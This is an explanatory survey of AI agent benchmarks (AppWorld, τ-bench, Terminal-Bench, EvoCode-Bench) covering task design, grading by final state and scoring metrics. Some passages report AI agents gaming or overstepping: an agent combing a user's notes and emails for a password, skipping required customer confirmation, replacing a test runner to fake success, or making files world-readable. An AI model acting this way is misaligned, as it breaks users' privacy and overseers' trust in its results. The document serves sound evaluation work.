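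The tasks come from 250 scenarios, each of which is a template with blanks. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, a follow-up benchmark, give the example of a request to buy a shirt on Amazon, with blanks for the colour and the size. A program fills in the blanks, picks a user and adjusts a copy of the database to suit. Each scenario yields three tasks in this way, for a total of 750. *HyperAgent* (2026) lists how they divide:

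| Set | Scenarios | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 35 | 105 |
| Development | 20 | 60 |
| Normal test | 56 | 168 |
| Challenge test | 139 | 417 |

The challenge tasks take longer and can involve apps that never appear in the training tasks. (The public release is slightly smaller than the original paper's count, with 90 training and 57 development tasks, as *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) notes.)

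### One task, from instruction to database

One AppWorld task asks the agent to play any song from the user's Spotify album library. *SkillSmith* (Jiang, Xie and Tang, 2026) prints parts of two attempts at it. Both agents found that Spotify needed a username and password and asked the helper app for the user's passwords. When they printed the list, the passwords showed up as asterisks.

The first agent, which ran on the fairly small model Qwen3.6-27B, took this for an error. It searched the user's notes, emails and files for the password, and then went on searching other apps. The second agent, which ran on a larger commercial model, realised that only the printout was masked. The variable in its program still held the real password, so it passed that to the login function. A complete solution might look like this, slightly simplified:

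```
accounts = apis.supervisor.show_account_passwords()
pw = [a["password"] for a in accounts if a["account_name"] == "spotify"][0]
token = apis.spotify.login(username=email, password=pw)["access_token"]
albums = apis.spotify.show_album_library(access_token=token)
apis.spotify.play_music(song_id=albums[0]["song_ids"][0], access_token=token)
```

In practice an agent writes this in pieces, running a line or two and reading the reply before deciding what to do next. The login returns a token, a temporary key for the other functions, and the library function returns a list of albums. The last line changes the database so that the user's music player has a current song.

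Writing code seems to suit this work better than calling one function at a time. A program can loop over two hundred emails in one step. On AppWorld-UL, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time when it could write programs and 27.3% when it used its built-in function calls.

### Grading by final state

AppWorld's tests compare the database before and after the task to check that every expected change is there and that nothing else has changed. If the user asked a question, they also check the answer. For the Spotify task, a test could look up the song that is playing and check whether it is on one of the user's saved albums. The test would accept any such song, however the program started it.

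Because the tests put few constraints on how an agent completes a task, they can check the result strictly. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user wants a coffee grinder from Amazon that fits a space of 6.3 by 6.3 inches and comes from a seller rated at least 4.5. One agent failed because it didn't apply the size limit, and the order would have been wrong however tidy its program was.

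Now suppose the agent picks the right grinder, but the user's shopping cart already contains two books that he is still thinking about. Checking out the whole cart would also buy the books, and emptying it first would lose his list. A test that only checked for an order with the right grinder would miss both of these unintended side effects. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests can also miss this kind of damage. AppWorld's starting database is fully known, so its tests can treat any unexpected change as a failure.

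However, comparing the two database states can't detect bad behaviour that leaves the data unchanged. The agent that searched the user's notes and emails for a password only read them. If it had found the password and played a song, it would have received full marks.

### Two of three variants

AppWorld reports two scores:

- **Task goal completion** (TGC) is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes all the tests.
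- **Scenario goal completion** (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which it does so for all three tasks.

*SkillForge* (2026) explains that the three tasks in a scenario differ in their requirements and starting data. SGC therefore shows whether an agent can handle a type of errand or just got one instance right. Suppose an agent buys the blue medium shirt and the red large one, but orders the green shirt in the wrong size. It has completed two of the three tasks (67%) but not the whole scenario, so its SGC is 0%.

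The gap between TGC and SGC depends on how failures are spread across scenarios. On the normal test set, an agent that solves exactly two of the three tasks in every scenario has a TGC of 66.7% and an SGC of 0%. An agent that solves all three tasks in 37 of the 56 scenarios, plus one task elsewhere, has the same TGC but an SGC of 66.1%. If each task succeeded independently with probability p, SGC would be about p³.

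Real agents fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original tasks on which their benchmark is based and 70.6% of the scenarios. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed about 62% of the scenarios, so the failures cluster somewhat in the harder ones.

SGC can also change substantially when TGC changes little. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) tests an agent with and without written advice from earlier tasks. On the normal test set, the advice raised GPT-4.1's TGC from 69.6% to 73.2% and its SGC from 50.0% to 64.3%, a net gain of six tasks and eight scenarios. Each newly completed scenario needs at least one newly solved task, so the agent must have solved at least eight new tasks and failed at least two that it had solved without the advice. The net gain in tasks doesn't show these failures,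 but someone who relied on one of those tasks would notice.

### Scores since 2024

The best of the early results came from GPT-4o. Princeton's leaderboard pages *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge* list it at 48.8% of the normal tasks and 30.2% of the challenge tasks, with an SGC of 32.1% and 13.0%. Two papers from the summer of 2026 have much higher scores. The table shows TGC in percent, for models without any added advice:

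| Model | Normal | Challenge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 30.2 | Princeton |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 | 70.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1 | 81.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5 | 89.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0 | 85.6 | Jiang and colleagues |

The two papers used different harnesses. Jiang and colleagues also drew 180 tasks at random from the whole benchmark to train their method and tested on the rest, so their test sets may not match the official ones exactly. Still, AppWorld is probably close to saturation, because there isn't much room above 94% and stronger models have since come out.

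The public leaderboard looks very different because few people have submitted recent models to it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* uses the leaderboard's data and covers eight models, the best of which is Qwen3-14B, a small open model. In February 2026, a team at Alibaba Cloud submitted a version of Qwen3-14B with extra training, which Wang and colleagues list at 86.9% on the normal set and 67.6% on the challenge set.

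Much of the difficulty for smaller models is not knowing how AppWorld works. Jiang and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B and attributed 33 to a missing rule or procedure, like the one about masked passwords. When they added general advice to the prompt and reran those 33 tasks, 26 succeeded. Their full method has a stronger model try out tasks and write a manual for the weaker one. With the manual, Qwen3.6-27B went from 36.3% to 78.6% on the normal set and needed about 10 actions per task instead of 36. A low score on AppWorld can therefore come from unfamiliarity with its quirks.

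Wang and colleagues found that giving GPT-5.1 a collection of rules learned from earlier tasks lowered its score on the challenge set from 52.5% to 49.9%. In the coffee grinder task, two irrelevant rules, including one about checking Spotify playback, distracted the agent from the size of the grinder. The agent succeeded once they removed both rules.

### When the user has to answer

An ordinary AppWorld task contains everything the agent needs to know, but in AppWorld-UL (for "user in the loop") the agent has to consult the user. The request may be ambiguous or impossible, or the user may want to approve a step first. Chen and colleagues produced the 516 tasks by rewriting tasks from 34 of the challenge scenarios by hand, at about six hours per rewrite.

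In one task, the user's brother has sent money over Venmo with a list of things to buy on Amazon. The user warns that his brother often forgets items, and the money doesn't match the total price. If the agent asks about this, the user checks with his brother and reports that the order should also include a paper shredder. A language model plays the user, but it can give out only the facts that Chen and colleagues prepared for the task. If the agent asks about anything else, it gets a reply such as "please decide it yourself". Of 312 replies checked, only four were wrong.

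Claude Opus 4.7 did best but completed only 48.6% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. A task counted as complete only if the agent asked every necessary question and passed the tests. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 78.1% of the tasks when its initial prompt included all the user's answers, and on 12.8% when the user refused to answer. Most of the added difficulty therefore comes from noticing that information is missing and asking for it. Coding agents also seldom asked for clarification in Baumann and colleagues' logs, so the same weakness probably matters in software work.

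Another common error was to ask the right question, act on the answer and then forget part of the original request. The same error can happen on a larger scale when a developer sends a follow-up.

### τ-bench and its simulated customers

The user in AppWorld-UL mostly waits for questions, but in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) a simulated customer contacts the agent, and the two talk until the customer is satisfied or gives up. The benchmark has 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has functions that read and change the company's database, and it must follow a policy document. GPT-4 played the customer, with instructions that the agent can't see.

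One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent should tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, and then process the return.

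The grade is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the two amounts. Otherwise it is 0. AppWorld accepts any song from the user's albums, whereas every τ-bench task has only one correct outcome. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues had to write the customers' instructions very carefully, because if Mei had no stated preference, she might choose the exchange in one run and the return in another. They ran each shop task more than 40 times to find instructions that were still ambiguous.

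An agent can leave the database correct and still serve the customer badly. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could skip this step and still pass.

GPT-4o did best in the original tests in June 2024, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. By June 2026, Claude models held the top places on the public shop leaderboard, with scores from 80.5% to 86.2%, according to Wang and colleagues.

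In the successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer can act as well as talk. It adds a phone company whose customers have technical problems. For example, a customer may have no mobile data because airplane mode is on. The agent can look up the account and change account settings, but only the customer can operate the phone, so the agent has to work out the cause and talk the customer through the fix. The tests check whether the phone works at the end.

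Barres and colleagues also let the agent control the phone directly, to separate the diagnosis from the conversation. Success rates were around 20% lower in the ordinary version, where the agent has to guide a customer. In that version, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects developers' own figures, lists the later Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

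Giving the simulated customer a phone also made the simulation more reliable, because the state of the phone limits what the customer can plausibly say. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 16% for the phone customers, and 6% for errors serious enough to affect the task. For the shop customers in τ-bench, the rates were 40% and 12%. Errors in the simulation therefore probably caused some of the failures on the shop tasks, and differences of a few points between the leading models there don't mean much.

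### All k attempts must succeed

A company that handles thousands of returns a day needs an agent that gets the same kind of request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then for that task

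pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has about a 41% chance (0.8^4) of succeeding four times in a row and a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The same agent can look unreliable or excellent, depending on which figure a company cites.

As with pass@k, testers have to estimate the value from n attempts, of which c succeed. The formula again comes from counting:

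pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

This is the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.33. Substituting 8/10 for p in p^k gives 0.41, but that method overestimates on average, for the same reason that the obvious formula for pass@k underestimates.

An agent that averages 80% across a benchmark has a pass^4 of 41% if it solves every task with the same probability, but 80% if it always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. GPT-4o's results on the shop tasks lie between these two cases. If it had solved every task with the same probability of 61%, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The measured value was just under 25%, so it must have solved a good number of tasks almost every time.

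Pass^k and a series of requests both involve multiplying probabilities. But each attempt in pass^k starts from the same restored database, so an error in the first attempt can't make the second one harder.

### The accounts reset and nobody keeps the code

An early action can limit what an agent can do later in the same task. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. GPT-4o exchanged the first item immediately, but the shop allows only one exchange per order, so it could no longer exchange the second. The agent should have collected the full list first, much as a programmer should ask what else will use a date before choosing its format.

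Both benchmarks load a fresh database for each task, so an agent's mistakes don't affect later tasks. An AppWorld agent that pays a roommate twice fails that task but never has to explain the missing money a week later. Some recent methods, such as the manual by Jiang and colleagues, carry advice for the agent from one task to the next, but not the state of the accounts.

Shen and colleagues name AppWorld as an example of the one-request format. The conversations in AppWorld-UL and τ-bench loosen this format a little, because the user can reveal a wish halfway through. But all those wishes are fixed in advance, and the tests still run once, at the end. Later benchmarks with simulated developers introduce new requirements after the agent has finished a piece of work.

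AppWorld also doesn't reuse the agent's code after it has run. Suppose a user asks the agent to request each roommate's share of this month's electricity bill on Venmo. The agent could write a program that looks up the roommates in the user's contacts, or it could read their names once and type them into the program. Both programs send the right requests and get full marks. If the user ran the program every month, the version with typed-in names would keep billing a roommate who had moved out.

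## Terminal-Bench: finishing a job in a command-line environment

Terminal-Bench is an environment-level benchmark in which an agent does a job at a command line, a text window where a user operates a computer by typing commands. The jobs include compiling programs, training models and configuring servers, so writing code is often only part of the work. As in AppWorld, the tests check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. Stanford University and the Laude Institute run the project, and outside developers contribute most of the tasks.

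### Fitting two peaks

Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). A person writes the reference solution as a script of commands.

One of the 80 original tasks, which Terminal-Bench presented at its launch in May 2025, is a routine piece of laboratory work. The agent gets a file with a Raman spectrum, a record of how strongly a material scatters light at different wavelengths. The spectrum has two known peaks. For each peak, the agent has to find the curve that fits best and save four numbers, which appear in the output format that Epoch AI prints as `x0`, `gamma`, `amplitude` and `offset`. A common formula for such a peak is

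y = amplitude × gamma² / ((x − x0)² + gamma²) + offset,

where x0 is the position of the peak, gamma sets its width, amplitude is its height and offset is the background level.

The task is difficult because the file gives the positions of Raman peaks as wavelengths in nanometres, while scientists usually give them as wavenumbers, in cm⁻¹. The agent has to convert between the two by dividing ten million by the value, so 1,580 cm⁻¹ becomes about 6,330 nanometres. The agent in the launch example looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers, so it fitted its curves to the wrong part of the data. Fitting software returns numbers even where there is no peak, and in this case they included negative heights and enormous widths. The agent announced a sanity check but didn't notice that these values made no sense.

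That agent was Terminus, a deliberately simple harness that the Terminal-Bench team wrote to compare models on equal terms. Its only tool is a terminal window, to which the model sends keystrokes. The window stays open throughout the task, so whatever the model starts keeps running until the model closes it. In another launch example, GPT-4.1 had to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from source code. It installed the text editor nano, failed to operate it properly, and gave up instead of starting over with a different tool.

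### Version 2.0 and its repairs

Scores on the first version soon rose. Claude Opus 4 led in May 2025 with 43.2%, which was the lowest of all the scores Anthropic published with the model (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Terminal-Bench on the Claude 4 Model Card*). A month later, an agent from the company Warp scored 52%, according to Terminal-Bench's *News* page.

Some of the original tasks were unreliable. One asked the agent to download a video from YouTube, which keeps changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. The team dropped this task from version 2.0, released in November 2025 with 89 harder tasks. Merrill and Shaw (2025) write in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that both people and language models checked every task extensively.

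They also introduced Harbor, the program that has run the benchmark since. For each attempt, Harbor starts a container, lets the agent work in it and then runs the tests. It can run thousands of cloud containers at once. Harbor fits the definition of an evaluation harness in Anthropic's guide, but Claude Code, Codex and Terminus do not.

The paper on version 2.0 is by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*. All the models and agents they tested scored below 65%, and they analysed the errors to find out what models and harnesses needed to improve. But some of the failures turned out to be the benchmark's fault. In May 2026 the team released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault:

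- Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since the team built them.
- Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.
- Some instructions didn't match their tests. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect.

Most of the model-harness combinations that the team retested did better on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%, and every task was now solved by at least one agent.

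The share of faulty tasks, 31%, is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro. Unlike OpenAI, the Terminal-Bench team published a discussion of each faulty task, which gives outsiders much of the audit trail that Ganhotra asks for.

The repaired version soon became saturated. On Harbor Hub's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard of 3 September 2026, the top five entries score between 85.8% and 87.4%, with margins of error of up to 1.9 points. GPT-6 Astra in Codex leads, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.1* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps to fund the benchmark. The choice of harness can change a score by more than the gaps between these entries. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic measured about 81% for the same model in a simpler harness.

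### How memory and time limits change scores

Leaderboards normally list the harness but rarely describe the hardware. Anthropic discovered how much the hardware matters when its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ones. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Gian Segato reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

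Each task in version 2.0 comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The software that runs a container guarantees it a set amount of these resources and shuts it down if it exceeds a separate limit. Anthropic had set both the guarantee and the limit to the recommended amount, so a container that briefly needed a little more memory crashed. The cloud service behind the official leaderboard let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

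Segato then ran the benchmark with six different limits, from the recommended amount to no limit at all, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The results changed in two stages:

1. When the limit rose to three times the recommended amount, container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate barely changed, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.
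2. When the limit disappeared altogether, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The agents were now solving some tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

In total, the success rate was 6 points higher without a limit than with the strictest one.

One example is the task `bn-fit-modify`, which asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs far less memory.

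Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of large tools. Both are reasonable to test, but a score is hard to interpret unless readers know which one it measures. Segato recommends that benchmark makers specify the guaranteed amount and the limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores stay about the same. For version 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount would meet both conditions.

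The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Fixing a bug in a Python project usually takes less memory than training a model or compiling an operating system.

A slower processor makes every compilation take longer, so the agent gets less done within its time limit. Slower responses from the model have the same effect. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it didn't measure this formally.

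An agent's score varies between runs even on identical hardware. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which attempt they used. Terminal-Bench now tells testers to make five attempts per task, which reduces this variation but not the effect of hardware differences, since all five normally run on the same setup. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

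### Version 3.0 and the separate grader

Version 3.0 appeared in July 2026 with 74 new tasks in seven domains. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists `live-database-cutover` and `payments-pipeline-fix`, but also `music-harmony`, `heat-pump-warranty` and `lean-midpoint-proof`. Depending on the task, the agent might submit a database, a trained model, a musical score or a design for a machine part.

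This broad coverage of computer work doesn't necessarily make the benchmark a better guide to how an agent handles ordinary programming. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' real work, so high scores may be weak evidence of how well an agent does routine jobs.

Before accepting a task, the makers run the reference solution, several leading agents and an agent that tries to cheat. Experts also check that the instruction and the tests match. Agents have internet access so that they can use their full set of tools. The instruction tells them not to look for solutions online, and Terminal-Bench calls this rule surprisingly effective.

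The other main change is in grading. Earlier versions ran the tests in the container where the agent had worked, so an agent with full control of that container could, for instance, replace the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success. Harbor now copies the agent's result files into a second container, which the agent never had access to, and runs the tests there. It also keeps the files, so the makers can correct a faulty test later and grade the same work again.

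The new tasks were much harder. These are the success rates, in percent, of models that took all three of the latest major versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |

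When version 3.0 was released, the best score was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The harder tasks also separate the models better. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0.

### Version 4.0 and what its number means

Version 4.0 followed in August 2026. It removed eight tasks, leaving 66, and fixed 19 others. According to the release notes, two of the eight were saturated, which the team defines as every latest-generation model solving the task in all five attempts. Models refused another two, solutions to two more had become public, and the last two had faults that the team couldn't fix.

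The team also followed Segato's method for setting resource limits. It ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they should need, then chose limits generous enough not to affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

The version 4.0 column in the table comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, and it suggests that the changes helped some models more than others. Claude Fable 5 solved the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks on version 3.0. Even if it had failed all eight removed tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 38% (25 of 66), and it scored 44.5% on version 4.0. The rest of the increase must come from the repaired tasks, the new limits, different settings or chance.

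More time is a plausible explanation. On version 3.0, Claude Fable 5 used about twice as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the old time limits may have lowered its score more. The two models had almost the same score in July, but on version 4.0 GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 37.3%.

The jump from 3.0 to 4.0 within about a month looks odd for what was mostly maintenance. It comes from a new rule that makes each part of the version number tell testers what to do with their old results:

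- **Rerun.** The first number goes up when something changes that the agent sees or uses, such as a task, an instruction, a tool or a time limit. Old attempts no longer count, and testers have to run the agents again.
- **Regrade.** The second number goes up when only the tests change. Testers can apply the new tests to the saved files.
- **Reuse.** The third number goes up for changes that can't affect a score, such as corrections to the documentation. Old results stay valid.

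Version 2.1 predates this rule. It changed instructions and resource limits, so under the rule it would get a new first number, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those on version 2.0. Version 4.1 follows the rule. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated tests.

On version 4.0, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. Artificial Analysis ran the same version itself and, by late November 2026, had published results that put Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. One task is worth 1.5 points, and the official margins of error are around 3 points for the leading models, so the order of these models is uncertain.

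Testers also differ in how they treat cheating. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, which includes version 4.1, scores an attempt as zero if the agent broke the rules to pass.

The top score has roughly doubled since July, mostly on the same tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister benchmark of 70 research tasks, shows a similar rise, from a best score of 30% reported for its first release to the 68.1% that Snorkel AI now lists for GPT-6 Astra. The Terminal-Bench team intends to replace tasks with harder ones as they become saturated. Scores may then fall even though the models haven't become worse, so a Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number.

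### Hours of work on one request

The tasks have become much longer as well as harder. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of about six minutes and 270,000 tokens per task in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results. On version 4.0, it used 8 billion tokens over five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. That is about 24 million tokens per attempt, or ninety times as many. The two testers used different harnesses and may count tokens differently, but this probably explains only part of the gap. The number of steps has also grown, and the chart of individual attempts on version 3.0 extends to 1,250.

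Over that many steps, an agent's earlier actions affect its later work. Suppose an agent is setting up the invoice export server and starts a small web server on port 8080 to try something out. Two hours later it finishes the real server, which won't start because the port is already in use. Nobody has reset the container, so the agent has to work out that its own test server is still running. The packages it installed, the settings it changed and the files it moved also remain, and can cause similar problems. A SWE-bench patch contains only changes to code, whereas here the agent's earlier work includes every change it has made to the machine.

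This is real persistence, but only within one request, while the goal stays fixed and nobody depends on the result yet. With eight hours available, the agent may have time to delete everything and start again.

The separate grader makes cheating harder, but it also narrows the test further, because only the result files leave the agent's container. If the agent made every file on the server readable by everyone to get rid of a permission error, the tests may not detect it. EvoCode-Bench extends Harbor to handle a series of requests in the same container, but Terminal-Bench sends a single instruction and discards the container after grading.

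An export server that writes a new file every night and never deletes any would therefore pass, because the container is gone before the second night. Only someone who had kept the server running would ask for files older than thirty days to be deleted.

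## EvoCode-Bench: one workspace under changing requirements

Shen and colleagues released EvoCode-Bench in May 2026 with 26 tasks, which contain 227 requests in total. In each task, an agent develops one program over 5 to 15 requests. It works in the same container throughout, and the conversation also continues, so the agent can look back at earlier requests.

### Requests that change earlier requests

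The makers label each request by its effect on the work so far, and one request can have several labels:

- An **extension** adds something and leaves existing behaviour alone.
- A **correction** adjusts existing behaviour.
- A **conflict** overturns an assumption behind the earlier work.

In the invoice example, adding monthly totals would be an extension, and switching to year-month-day dates would be a conflict. Every task has at least one correction and one conflict, and 110 of the 227 requests contain a correction or a conflict.

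The blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes a task with eight requests in which the agent writes `buildctl`, a tool that builds the parts of a software project in the right order. At first, when one part fails, the tool must keep building the parts that don't depend on it. The fifth request reverses this, so that after a failure the tool starts nothing new and marks the remaining parts as `cancelled`. The agent can't delete the old behaviour, because it must stay available through the `--keep-going` option.

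The user's requests follow a fixed script. In 16 tasks, the first request is detailed and the follow-ups are brief. In six others, every request is a full specification. In the remaining four, a file in the project holds the lasting requirements, and a request may be only a notice that this file has changed.

### Cumulative tests in a task with 15 requests

In one of the longest tasks, the agent builds `dpipe`, a command-line tool that reads tables, checks and transforms them, and writes exactly the same output whenever it runs on the same data. The tool records checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, so that users can tell whether a file has changed. Three of the 15 requests change how it does this:

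- Request 5 moves the checksums from separate files into a manifest, a file that lists the outputs, and changes the formula from SHA-256 to BLAKE2b.
- Request 10 replaces the manifest's `blake2b` field with two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm`, and adds a command that compares two manifests.
- Request 15 changes the formula for the checksums of individual table rows from MD5 to SHA-256.

After request 10, the cumulative tests check the two new fields, the new command, and everything from the first nine requests that still holds, such as the identical output. They no longer require a `blake2b` field, and a manifest that still contains one is wrong. Suppose an agent renames the field where the program writes the manifest, but not where the older `verify` command reads it. A test of the latest request alone might pass because the new manifest looks right, but the cumulative tests also run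 `verify` and catch the regression.

The tests check only what the program does, not its function names or file layout. Before release, the makers applied their own reference solutions in order and confirmed that the tests passed after every request.

### MT@4 and SR

The main score, MT@4, comes from four attempts at each task. An attempt ends at the first request after which any cumulative test fails, and all later requests count as failures too. This is called fail-stop scoring. Let r(a, i) be 1 if attempt a passes request i and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of requests. The score for the task is

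(1/N) × Σᵢ maxₐ r(a, i),

and MT@4 is the average over all tasks. Since an attempt can't continue after a failure, the formula gives the share of requests that the most successful attempt completed.

Suppose the four attempts at a five-request task first fail at requests 2, 3, 3 and 5. They complete 1, 2, 2 and 4 requests, so the task earns 4/5, or 0.8. On average, an attempt completes 9/20 of the requests, or 0.45.

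The second score, SR (for "single-round"), tests each request separately. The benchmark first applies the reference solutions for all earlier requests, and the agent then makes one attempt at the next one:

SR = (requests passed from the reference state) / 227.

For request 5 in the example, the agent would start from a correct program that already implements the first four requests. Both scores use the same cumulative tests.

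### Results for 13 agents

All 13 agents used Terminus-2, a version of the simple harness from Terminal-Bench. Newer models have since replaced most of them. The scores are in percent, and a task counts as completed if at least one of the four attempts passes its last request:

| Model | MT@4 | SR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
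| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6 | 56.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 29.4 | 57.3 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.4 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.7 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0.0 |

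SR exceeds MT@4 by 22 to 40 points for every model except MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Shen and colleagues explain the exception by the fact that 60% of MiMo's failures in the multi-request runs came at the first request. That explains a low MT@4, but not why the model scored even lower when it started from correct code.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR but third on MT@4, which the paper presents as a sign that persistent work changes the ranking. The evidence for this is weak. The top three models are within five points of one another on SR, and one task is worth almost four points of MT@4. The 12 models other than MiMo rank in nearly the same order on both scores, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

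The harness may matter more than the choice between similar models. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 14.1% of the requests with the Terminus-2 harness and 44.7% with Claude Code.

### How much of the gap comes from the agent's own code

The comparison favours MT@4, which counts the best of four attempts, while SR counts a single attempt. At the first request, where both conditions start from the same files, this advantage makes MT@4 higher. From the second request on, SR is higher despite the advantage, and the gap would be wider with one attempt each. Shen and colleagues make this argument in response to the objection that the comparison is unfair, and it answers the objection well.

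The stopping rule is a bigger problem for the comparison. In SR, a failed request costs only itself, while in MT@4 it also costs every request after it. Imagine an agent that fulfils any request with probability 0.75, no matter who wrote the existing code. On a task with nine requests, about the average length, its SR would be 75%. A single attempt that stops at the first failure would complete

(0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁹) / 9,

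or 31% of the requests on average. The best of four independent attempts would complete 65%. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same places, so the result would probably lie between these figures. Claude Opus 4.7's scores, 76.7 and 54.0, look much like this. A gap of this size could therefore arise even if the agent's own code did no harm at all.

The paper attributes much of the decline over a task to the accumulated state of the workspace. Every task has at least five requests, so this can be checked fairly over the first five. Averaged over the 13 agents, the share of tasks with an attempt still running falls from 46.7% after request 1 to 36.4%, 26.9%, 22.8% and 21.3% after requests 2 to 5. But among attempts that passed one request, the share that also passed the next was 78%, 74%, 85% and 93%. These shares should fall if the agents' code became steadily harder to build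 on, but instead they rise after the second. Some damage may still be hidden, because weak agents and hard tasks drop out early.

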